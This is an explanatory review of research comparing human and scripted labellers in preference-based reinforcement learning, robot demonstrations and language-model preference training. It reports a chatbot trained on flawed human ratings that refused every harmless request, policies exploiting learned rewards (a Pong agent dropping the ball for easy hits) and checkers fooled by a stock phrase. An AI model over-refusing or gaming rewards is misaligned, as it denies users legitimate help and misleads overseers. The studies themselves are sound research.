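Ibarz and colleagues made the same comparison on nine Atari games, with a different learning algorithm that started from an expert player's demonstrations. Contractors gave up to 6,800 labels per game. Policies trained on their labels scored higher than those trained on the scripted labeller's only in Beamrider, a shooting game. They scored about the same in most other games, and clearly lower in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

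A policy can score badly because the reward model fits the labels poorly or because the policy fails to maximise the learned reward. Both can happen with a human or a scripted labeller. With human labels, the cause can also be mislabelling or a goal that differs from the game's score.

To measure the effect of mislabelling alone, the researchers corrupted the oracle's labels at several rates. Their contractors had mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and errors at those rates barely reduced performance in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a maze of rooms and rarely earns points. Most pairs of clips from such a game are ties, so few labels are informative. If one pair in 20 contains a reward, 340 of 6,800 labels are informative, and a labeller who picks a winner in 5% of the ties adds 323 meaningless preferences.

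The contractors' different goals explain more of the shortfall in Breakout and Pong. They prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. They also preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The researchers expected this to help, but it created "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

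These errors are systematic, although extra feedback did significantly improve the human-taught policy in one game, Pong. The oracle needed very few labels to teach that game. Sometimes human labels were merely coarse. In Q\*bert, the human-trained reward model couldn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two within a short clip, but over 1,000 steps its total predicted reward still followed the game's score well.

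People's advantage in Enduro disappeared with the newer algorithm. Without demonstrations, Christiano and colleagues' algorithm had scored 0 with oracle labels, but the newer algorithm scored 1,600 with them. Human shaping had apparently made up for the earlier algorithm's poor exploration, and a better learner no longer needed it.

The mislabelling rate of 5% to 10% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers identified mistakes. If they counted every disagreement with the game's score, the rate would include deliberate choices, such as penalising a death. The analysis of the learned rewards is also limited to one human run per game.

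### Reward models that remember

How far human labels fall short of scripted ones also depends on the assumptions built into the reward model about how people judge. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three reward models on recorded behaviour from simulated robots. The standard model scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The second also takes into account what happened earlier in the clip. The paper's own model, the Preference Transformer, does this too and gives some moments more weight, so that a fall can count for more than several seconds of good walking.

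The researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset, and a script labelled the same pairs by task reward. The table gives average scores over eight training runs. For the mazes and walking tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the robot arm, the scores are success rates in percent.

| Reward model | Maze, script | Maze, people | Walking, script | Walking, people | Arm, script | Arm, people |
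|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 | 20 | 80 | 62 | 77 | 73 |
| With memory | 39 | 24 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 | 49 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 75 |

Replacing the script with people lowered performance on the walking tasks by 18 points with the standard model but raised it by 4 with the Preference Transformer. The teachers and their labels were the same in both cases, so much of the apparent human shortfall arose because the standard model couldn't represent what people were judging.

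The ranking of the models on the walking tasks also changed. The model with memory came first with scripted labels and the Preference Transformer came first with human labels, so a researcher who tested only with a script would have picked the wrong model for human teachers. But the memory model's lead with scripted labels comes from one of the four walking datasets, where it scored 86 and the Preference Transformer scored 39, both with large variation between runs. On the other three, the Preference Transformer led by about 94 to 85 even with scripted labels.

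Kim and colleagues found that people and the script often disagreed about which clip was better, in every group of tasks. In a maze that an ant robot has to cross, for example, people considered which way the ant was heading, and the script did not. In another pair of clips, the script chose an ant that was nearer the goal but had flipped over, while people chose the ant still on its feet.

People had been instructed to judge this way, marking down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer. A programmer could write the same rule into a script, so the example shows a poor script more than a general limit of scripts. The better labels also didn't consistently produce better policies. With the Preference Transformer, policies trained on human labels scored 19 points higher than those trained on scripted labels on one of the large-maze datasets and 25 points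 lower on another.

In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested DPPO, a method that skips the reward model and trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. They compared it with two versions of the Preference Transformer, one using the reinforcement learning algorithm CQL and the other using IQL. They left out the maze tasks because of what they call a "crucial bug" in the simulator.

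With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on the walking and running tasks, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2. Switching to scripted labels changed the scores of DPPO and the IQL version little, but the CQL version did much worse. DPPO ranked first with both kinds of labels.

Results can differ as much between laboratories as between teachers. An and colleagues trained the IQL version on the human labels that Kim and colleagues had published. It averaged about 70 on the four walking datasets that both studies used, compared with 84 in the original study.

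### Fifty votes per pair

The studies discussed so far used one human label per pair, so individual mistakes could affect the result. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues largely removed that problem in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) by asking 50 people about every pair and training on the majority answer. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements.

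The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run. Every 20,000 training steps, the crowd judged 200 pairs of clips, and the researchers used 100 of the usable pairs to update the reward model. After ten rounds, labelling stopped at step 190,000, and the policy kept training without new labels until step 500,000. The researchers repeated the experiment with a scripted labeller in place of the crowd. They divided each policy's return by that of a policy trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two performed equally well.

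| Period | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Script | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average, steps 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on people's labels did better than those trained on the scripted labeller's after the first round, but worse after the last. The averages over the whole labelling period are almost equal, so the early lead was short. The ratios also exaggerate that lead, because even the policy trained on the true reward had barely started learning. A score of 1.01 for running probably means that none of the policies could run yet.

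The late shortfall is more important, and random mistakes can't be the main reason for it. If each person independently picked the worse clip 30% of the time, a majority vote of 50 people would still be right in more than 99% of pairs. Yet in the first round the majority agreed with the script on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Most of that disagreement must come from something the voters shared.

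### Why ties matter

People across the crowd often used the option to call two clips equally good. The script never called a tie in the first round, because the walker's reward is a continuous number and two clips hardly ever earn the same total.

A tie affects the reward model differently from a preference. If P is the predicted chance that clip A wins, the loss for a tie is

−½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P)

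When a label calls two clips equal, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, if the model gives both the same score. It rises to 1.55 if the model scores A three points higher. When the label declares A the winner, the loss at that three-point gap is only 0.05, and it keeps falling as the gap widens.

Early in training, the two clips being compared usually both show the walking robot flailing on the ground. If they earn rewards of 4.1 and 4.0, the script's preference for the first trains the reward model to score two equally useless behaviours differently, whereas a person can call a tie and keep the scores close. Metcalf and colleagues think this is why people's labels worked better at first, but they didn't test it by letting the script call ties too. In Ibarz and colleagues' version of Enduro, the script also chose between nearly identical clips, and the policy still learned to play well. However,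 that policy was trained with thousands of labels, while the walking robot had 100.

The same habit may become a weakness once the robot moves well. Two good walks can look alike to a person but earn different rewards, so the script can still identify the better one. By the last round, people comparing walking or running clips called ties about as often as they preferred one clip. For standing, people increasingly preferred one clip, yet the shortfall was by far the largest, so ties can't explain the whole late gap. The crowd may have consistently favoured postures that earn less reward.

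### Agreement is not accuracy

The 50 voters increasingly agreed on which clip looked better. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Over the same period, the voters' answers went from more useful than the script's for raising the score to less useful.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether agreement could identify the best training data. Using the first round's labels, they trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement.

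| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than randomly chosen pairs for standing and walking, and their small advantage for running was within the normal variation between runs. The agreement measure scores a tie as zero, so selecting for high agreement removes close calls and keeps obvious ones. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results, which suggests that training a reward model requires both clear preferences and near-ties.

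This test had only 173 usable pairs, so the highest and lowest groups of 100 shared at least 27 pairs. The researchers also ran it only on the first round, when agreement was poor. Filtering might work better later in training.

The more recent *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a modest gap between scripted and human labels. Its method applies labels from a few pairs of clips (ten in the main experiments) to similar-looking unlabelled clips. The method averaged 78.6 over seven datasets with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. One walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, accounts for about four fifths of that difference. Two of the scripted results are identical, possibly because of a copying error, so the averages are approximate.

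### Graded by the script's own reward

Human labels tended to work better than scripted ones when the learner had trouble finding points and people rewarded useful steps towards them, as in Enduro. Scripted labels tended to work better when the remaining differences in behaviour were small, as with a walker that already moves well, or when people rewarded behaviour that didn't lead to points, such as staying alive in Montezuma's Revenge by doing nothing.

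But these experiments graded policies by the same reward function that the script used to label clips, much as ConvLab's simulator gave its own script an advantage. A policy trained by people who want something slightly different loses points even if it does exactly what they want. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by removing penalties for large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints, because labellers can't see them in a video. Kim and colleagues' walking tasks kept a penalty for effort. Labellers were supposed to take energy into account but could only guess at it from the way the robot moved.

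The scoring rule can't explain every case where human labels led to worse results. A Pong policy that drops the ball to get an easy hit is bad by almost anyone's standard. The contractors who penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge presumably didn't want a player that stands still, so their labels failed to convey their goals. The walker that scored 0.61 for standing is harder to judge, because the 50 voters might have been satisfied with its posture.

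A blind test could settle which teacher is better by having people watch a script-taught and a human-taught policy side by side and choose the better one. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test in the mazes, in which the researchers were the judges and preferred the Preference Transformer's policies to those from the other two reward models. But all the policies had learned from human labels, so the test didn't compare the two kinds of teacher.

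People can't be compared with a scripted labeller on tasks without a known reward function, because the script needs that function to produce its labels. On one such task, Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 of their own labels, in less than an hour. Kim and colleagues later taught it double backflips with 300 labels.

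## Do human demonstrations train worse robots than machine-made ones?

Robot arms can learn from demonstrations by people or machines, and neither source is consistently better. In experiments published between 2021 and 2024, simulated arms learned better from a skilled person's demonstrations than from recordings of a reinforcement learner. But a real arm learned to load a dish rack better from a planning program's demonstrations than from a person's, and robots learned kitchen tasks better from thousands of altered copies of human demonstrations than from the originals.

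The results differ partly because "machine-made" covers very different data. A planner computes a path from the objects' positions and makes much the same motion each time. Researchers can also train a policy by reinforcement learning and record its attempts, which are only as good as the policy. Other programs adapt a few human demonstrations to new scenes, so the new demonstrations keep the person's way of doing the task.

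### One operator or six

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared demonstrators in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* by having people steer simulated robot arms with a smartphone. For most tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. For a second set, all six operators in the study gave 50 each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

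To produce the machine data, the researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning, saved it at regular intervals and recorded 300 attempts by each saved version. The policy could learn only the two easiest tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can between bins, so the harder tasks, such as fitting a square nut over a rod, have only human data.

The table shows the best success rate from each training run, averaged over three runs. Plain cloning uses only the current moment, while cloning with memory also uses what happened earlier. BCQ is a reinforcement learning method that learns from recorded data.

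| Task | Demonstrator | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Saved policies | 65% | 71% | 91% |
| | One skilled operator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Six operators | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Can | Saved policies | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| | One skilled operator | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| | Six operators | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Nut | One skilled operator | 79% | 84% | 50% |
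| | Six operators | 53% | 78% | 14% |

Cloning did worst on the machine data, probably because it copies failures along with successes, not because the data was irregular. Most of the saved policies that generated the data never completed the task, and even the last few succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time.

The human operators' skill made a large difference to the results. The researchers trained separate policies on 100 demonstrations from each pair of operators. On the nut task, plain cloning succeeded 59% of the time with the experienced pair, 27% with the adequate pair and 22% with the inexperienced pair. For cloned policies with memory, the rates were 66%, 45% and 39%. The inexperienced pair took 357 steps on average to fit the nut, almost twice as many as the experienced pair, which gives a cloned policy more steps over which errors can compound.

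The effect of poor demonstrations depended on the learner. When the researchers added the inexperienced pair's 100 demonstrations to the experienced pair's, plain cloning fell from 59% to 47%, but cloning with memory rose from 66% to 73%. Memory probably helps because people's actions depend on more than what they see at that instant. If an operator pauses before a grasp, a network that uses only a single moment can't distinguish the start of the pause from its end.

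The policies also predicted a mixture of likely motions, which let them follow one of several good routes without averaging them. When the researchers made the network output a single motion, success on the six-operator data fell. The largest drop was on a task where two arms pass a hammer between them, with the policy losing 58% of its earlier success rate. This is the study's clearest sign that the demonstrations varied in strategy, although a mixture can also help with uneven noise.

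### A ranking that reversed

BCQ beat both kinds of cloning on machine data but lost to both on human data for the can and nut tasks. It uses a record of which attempts succeeded to estimate the value of each action, then picks the best among actions like those in the data, so it should be able to learn from a mixture of good and bad attempts.

The researchers tested this with an operator who recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one putting the can in the right bin and the other throwing it out of reach. BCQ succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 64% for plain cloning. Mandlekar and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such algorithms on human data as well as machine data.

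But the amount of data may explain part of the reversal. The machine data for the can task contained 3,900 attempts and 585,000 steps, while the skilled operator's 200 demonstrations had about 23,000 steps. A method that estimates the value of actions may need more examples than people supplied.

A much larger comparison reached a similar conclusion about adversarial imitation learning, in which one network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the teacher's, and the learner earns reward for behaviour the network classifies as the teacher's. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on artificial and human demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that algorithms tested only on artificial demonstrations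 during development may perform poorly with human ones.

### Loading a dish rack in reverse

Limoyo, Konar and colleagues (2023), in *Working Backwards*, collected demonstrations on a real robot without a person. The plates start in the dish rack, where they are supposed to end up. A planner chooses a grasp, and the arm lifts a plate out while recording its path. The arm then follows the path backwards to return the plate to its slot, which produces a demonstration of placing it. The researchers made the arm yield to contact forces as the gripper closed, so that it didn't push the plate against the rack, and used touch sensing to detect and correct shallow grasps. With both measures, the robot collected 128 demonstrations without help.

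For comparison, the researchers collected hand-guided demonstrations, in which a person moves the arm through the task. Policies trained on the robot's own demonstrations did about 20% better at almost every dataset size. Policies trained on the hand-guided demonstrations often set the plate at a bad angle or opened the gripper at the wrong time. Policies trained on the robot's demonstrations, in which the arm always stopped and then let go in the same way, never had the gripper problem.

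Limoyo and colleagues think the human demonstrations were of lower quality than the robot's. The human demonstrations averaged 41.7 steps (about 8.3 seconds), compared with 29.4 steps (about 5.9 seconds) for the robot's. They also varied more in length, with a standard deviation of 5.7 steps compared with 2.2. The researchers suggest that people make unwanted movements and stop to think.

However, the robot's data also benefited from small random errors, typically about half a centimetre and half a degree, that the program added to the first three quarters of each path during collection. In a separate test, adding such errors raised success from 72% to 88%, a gain about as large as the whole advantage over human teaching. The researchers did not compare hand-guided demonstrations with robot ones that lacked the added errors, so the 20% can't be attributed to regularity alone.

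Random errors can help because they move the arm slightly off its usual path, so the training data covers more of the situations the learner might drift into. Policies trained on this data were better at adjusting a plate's position before letting go. The program could also keep the errors small and stop them before the final placement, which a person with a shaky hand can't do.

The evidence comes from one task, with only 24 trials of each kind of policy at each data size. Chance could easily produce a 20-point difference in one such comparison, but is less likely to produce one at nearly every size.

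Some of the extra time people take may not be a mistake. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, argue that people often aim for an acceptable result instead of the best one. In the game Lunar Lander, a novice may be content with a slow, jerky landing as long as the craft doesn't crash. Their method is designed to beat each demonstration on measures such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. They report that, in tests on human and artificial demonstrations, it imitated the best parts of the data more closely than earlier methods and earned competitive scores overall.

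### Fifty originals or 3,000 copies

A large set of machine-made demonstrations can start with a small set of human ones. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, describe a program that works as follows:

1. It cuts each human demonstration into segments, each concerned with one object, such as grasping a mug.
2. In a new scene, it picks a recorded segment and shifts and rotates the gripper's path to match the object's new position. If the person approached the mug from 10 cm above the handle, the new path does the same.
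3. It joins the segments with straight-line motions, and the robot carries out the result.
4. It keeps the attempt only if the robot completes the task.

In *RoboCasa*, Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues (2024) used this program for 24 simulated kitchen tasks. Four operators gave 50 demonstrations of each task, and the program turned these into 3,000. The researchers then trained a fairly small network by cloning and tested it on objects it had not seen. The last column averages their results for the eight tasks of picking up an object and putting it somewhere else.

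| Demonstrations per task | All tasks | Pick-and-place tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 human | 28.8% | 4% |
| 100 generated | 26.3% | 2% |
| 300 generated | 35.0% | 9% |
| 3,000 generated | 47.6% | 24% |

The advantage of the generated data came from its volume. Training on a hundred copies worked no better than training on the 50 originals, and the 2.5-point difference could be chance. If the success rate rises steadily each time the number of copies doubles, about 140 copies would match the 50 originals. A single copy was therefore less useful for training than a human demonstration, even though the program had kept only successful attempts. Nasiriany and colleagues noticed that many of the copies contained jerky motions and collisions.

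The 2023 study found that machine-made demonstrations came closer to matching human ones. On several tasks, policies trained on 200 copies of 10 human demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on 200 human ones. Those tasks involved far less varied scenes than RoboCasa's 120 kitchens, which may be why 10 originals were enough. Increasing the number of copies from 200 to 1,000 helped a lot, but a further increase to 5,000 added little.

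Machine-made motions can also be hard to learn. For safety, Mandlekar and colleagues used longer joining motions on a real arm, 50 steps instead of 5. When they made the same change in simulation, success fell from 99% to 69% at stacking blocks in varied positions and from 51% to 11% at a sorting task. They suspect that the slow joining motions had too little connection with what the camera showed. On the real arm, the standard policy stacked blocks 36% of the time, while a newer type of policy, Diffusion Policy, reached 76% with the same demonstrations.

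### Poor teachers, copied a thousand times

The 2023 study also tested whether the original demonstrator's skill still mattered after copying. The researchers took 10 demonstrations of the nut task from each of three operators, one skilled, one adequate and one inexperienced, and made 1,000 copies from each set. Policies that worked from camera images succeeded about 90% of the time with all three sets. When the nut and rod could start in a wider range of positions, the success rate was 73% with the skilled operator's set and 59% with the inexperienced operator's.

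Both studies used the nut task and cloning with memory, and both included policies that received the objects' exact positions. Their results can therefore go in one table, although some training details may have differed.

| Demonstrations of the nut task | Success |
|---|---|
| 100 by the inexperienced pair | 39% |
| 100 by the experienced pair | 66% |
| 200, half by each pair | 73% |
| 300 by all six operators | 78% |
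| 200 by one skilled operator | 84% |
| 1,000 copies of 10 by an inexperienced operator | 95% |
| 1,000 copies of 10 by a skilled operator | 98% |

The difference in teachers' skill changed the result by 27 points with 100 demonstrations, but by only 3 with 1,000. On this task, having more demonstrations more than made up for poor teaching. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that large amounts of data may reduce the harm from low-quality demonstrations.

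The filter probably helped as well. Some originals produce far more successful copies than others. In a gear-assembly task, three of the ten originals produced over 850 of the 1,000 copies, so the program may have dropped many of the worst motions. Each set also came from a single operator. Someone who always hesitates at the same point is slow but predictable, and the learner never had to reconcile different people's habits.

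Differences in strategy seem to have done little harm when the learner could represent them. Replacing one skilled operator with six of mixed skill lowered success on the nut task by 26 points with plain cloning, but by 6 points when the learner had memory. Both drops include the effect of poor skill, though the six operators also provided 100 more demonstrations, which may have offset some of the loss. Designers can also reduce the variety by asking demonstrators for compatible examples.

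The share due to random noise is harder to estimate. The 27-point skill gap combines missed grasps with slowness and hesitation, which may be consistent habits rather than random errors. To isolate noise, researchers would have to add known errors to good human demonstrations and measure how much success drops. When Limoyo and colleagues added known errors to a robot's demonstrations, success went up.

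## How much does label noise cost when language models are trained on preferences?

The harm from label noise is easiest to measure by adding known errors to the labels and training a model on them. In experiments on language models published between 2024 and 2026, random errors usually did modest damage until they reached about 30% of the labels, and much more beyond 40%. Systematic errors could do serious damage while affecting far fewer labels. In one OpenAI experiment, a gap in the annotators' instructions affected about 1% of the preference data, and the trained model refused every harmless request in the test.

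### Adding errors to a gold standard

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested models on summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. For each task they trained a large "gold" reward model on human preferences and used it as an oracle labeller, treating its scores as the truth.

A smaller model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped them at random into four pairs. They then labelled the pairs with one of three kinds of error:

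- Random flips reverse every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they mostly affect pairs with similar scores.
- Gaussian errors come from adding a random amount to each answer's score before comparing the totals.

Gao and colleagues varied the rate of each kind of noise from 5% to 50% and trained the smaller model on the labels with DPO. They measured the win rate, which is how often the gold model scored the trained model's answer above one from the same model before DPO. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

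At noise rates below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half the time. At 50%, where labels contain no information, it won less than half the time, so training on them was worse than not training.

The formula for the number of labels needed, 1/(1 − 2ε)², suggests why a large dataset can lose most of its information before the policy gets much worse. With 30% of labels flipped, 100,000 pairs carry about as much information about a close preference as 16,000 clean pairs, which may still be plenty. With 45% flipped, they carry about as much as 1,000 clean pairs.

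At the same noise rate, the three kinds of error did similar harm. But none of them favored, for example, longer or more flattering answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm systematic errors do. The gold model that supplied the labels also scored the results, and no person checked whether the answers were better. The models were from the T5 family, which is small and old by current standards.

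Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. Given these results, cleaning the labels would bring a modest gain if the true rate is near 20%, while a few percentage points of noise could make a large difference if it is near 40%.

### Why dropping close pairs helped

The researchers then tried to reduce the damage. Dropout, a common protection against overfitting that disables random parts of the network during training, significantly lowered the win rate at higher settings. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help either.

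Filtering worked better. The researchers used the gold scores and the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate a confidence level for each pair, then dropped pairs below a threshold. An 80% threshold removed over half the data but consistently improved results for stochastic and Gaussian errors, although it did not help with random flips.

The difference comes from where the errors are. A confidence of 80% corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. In the summarising task, with stochastic errors at an overall rate of 20%, the labeller's chance of error was

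1 / (1 + exp(gap / 0.9))

The error rate is 44% for a gap of 0.2, 18% for 1.39, and 3% for 3, so dropping the close pairs removes many errors. Random flips are equally common at every gap, so filtering shrinks the data without making it less noisy. A threshold of 99% left so little data that results suffered for every kind of error.

The test gave filtering an advantage because its confidence values came from the gold model. A designer with such a model could correct the labels instead. Close pairs can also be useful, as in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment with a simulated walker.

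### Accurate rankings, weaker signals

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, report a result that seems at first to contradict the steep losses in win rate. They randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and found that the accuracy of reward models trained on them changed little until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. They don't give a separate threshold for each dataset, but they do report the share of its best accuracy that each model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

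| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because a reward model that guesses is right half the time. If the 7-billion-parameter model's best accuracy on HH-RLHF was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave an accuracy of about 55%, and the model would have lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The loss was much smaller on UltraFeedback and on LMSYS, a collection of votes on chatbot answers.

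HH-RLHF may have had the worst results because its labels were already noisy. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping 30% at random would raise the total to 40%, since some flips correct errors but more create them. Shen and colleagues also suspect that this dataset had more existing noise than the others, because the reward model's confidence fell faster on it as they flipped more labels. Gao and colleagues' rates include all the noise, because their gold scores define which labels are right. A 30% noise rate can therefore mean different amounts of noise in the two studies.

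As more labels were flipped, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% in every dataset. The models usually still ranked the better answer first, but by a smaller margin. With 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the average difference between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.183 to 0.086. A smaller difference is normally better, but a model that always predicted 50% would score zero on this measure without ranking the answers at all.

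Smaller margins can weaken a policy even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a teacher prefers the better of two answers 90% of the time, and a reward model fits the noisy labels exactly. The policy starts by giving each answer half the time, and training maximises its reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from that starting point. The best policy under this rule gives the better answer with probability

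1 / (1 + exp(−gap / λ))

The table uses a λ of 0.5, the penalty weight in Gao and colleagues' main experiment.

| Noise rate | Labels for the better answer | Learned gap | Ranking correct? | Policy gives the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | Yes | 99% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | Yes | 95% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | Yes | 79% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | Yes | 66% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but the policy gives the worse answer 1% of the time in the first row and 34% in the last. A designer could offset this by reducing the penalty. With 30% noise, a λ of 0.15 would bring the policy back to giving the better answer 99% of the time. However, the penalty also stops the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. A stronger penalty failed to help Gao and colleagues, perhaps because it further restrains a policy that already has a weak signal.

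Neither study tests this link directly. Shen and colleagues trained no policies, and Gao and colleagues trained policies on the noisy labels without a reward model. A direct test would train reward models on labels flipped at several rates, measure the models' accuracy and margins, and then train a policy with each reward model.

### Some preferences tolerate more noise

Im and Li's theory is that compact, well-separated clusters of prompts protect against noise. They tested it on Anthropic datasets of statements that do or don't express a particular behaviour. They avoided HH-RLHF for this test because they estimated its existing noise at 25% to 30%.

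In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the internal vectors for these statements nearly met the theory's assumptions. Their lengths varied by less than 1%, and their cosine similarity to the centre of their own cluster averaged 0.956. The proof treats each answer as a single token, so it provides little evidence about long replies.

Im and Li flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points and averaged ten training runs at each step. On statements about making "acausal trades", where the clusters were far apart, accuracy held up to a fairly high noise rate and then fell. On statements about removing safety precautions, where the clusters were closer, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. The pattern was similar across DPO and two related methods, and when the errors were concentrated on ambiguous examples.

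Tolerance of noise depended on the model as well as the data. The distance between the clusters for the safety statements was 3.3 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 5.1 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. Tolerance increased in the same order. For the acausal statements, the two 8-billion-parameter models had distances of 18.3 and 19.5, but beyond a certain distance, further separation made little difference.

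A designer can measure this distance before training to estimate how much noise the model is likely to tolerate. However, the experiments measured only how often the models identified the preferred response, not whether the models' own answers got worse.

### Written rules against human ratings

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, compared human labels with a reward based on written rules. The task was to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely while still answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The rule-based reward works as follows:

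1. The researchers divide good and bad behaviour into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental".
2. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer.
3. Written rules specify which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request.
4. A program multiplies the probabilities by fitted weights, adds them up, and adds the total to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness.

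There are only about 20 weights, and a laptop can fit them in minutes using machine-written example answers. Humans labeled only 518 answers, and the researchers used those labels to improve the questions they put to the grading model.

For the human baseline, annotators with months of experience in similar work collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The team trained a reward model on these ratings in the usual way. A third chatbot learned only from helpfulness data. Researchers from the team then judged all three chatbots' answers without knowing which had written each. The last column is the F1 score, 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the values in the first two columns.

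| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained on rules best balanced safety against needless refusals, but the one trained on human ratings was the safest. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an independent safety classifier flagged 1.2% of answers from the chatbot trained on human ratings, compared with 4.8% for the one trained on rules. Which teacher did better depends on how much an unsafe answer matters compared with a needless refusal. The F1 score weights them equally, and even the chatbot with no safety training had a higher F1 score than the one trained on human ratings.

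The main problem with the annotators' data was systematic. The first chatbot trained on their ratings refused every harmless request in the test set. The instructions had asked for varied answers without specifying how often to include a bad refusal, and only a third of the harmless prompts had one. The reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones, so it hardly learned that refusing could be wrong. Mu and colleagues added refusals by hand and retrained to get the results in the table. Some annotators also preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help people elsewhere.

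Carelessness did not cause either problem, so the study is weak evidence about how much random human error harms training. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of who judges the answers, because the rules scored each new answer directly during training, while the human ratings affected training only through a reward model, where they made up 1% of the data.

The rule-based reward makes mistakes too, because a language model decides which statements are true. The largest grading model was right 93.6% of the time on the hand-labelled answers, and the smallest 43.8%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use for subjective tasks such as essay writing, because what makes an answer good is difficult to write down.

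### When the answer checker is wrong

Rule-based teachers can also mislabel answers, even in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with the correct one or run the code. Reinforcement learning with these automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that a checker expecting 1/3 may reject 12/36. They cite an analysis in which 38% of the answers a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. Language models used as checkers can be too lenient instead, and some accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

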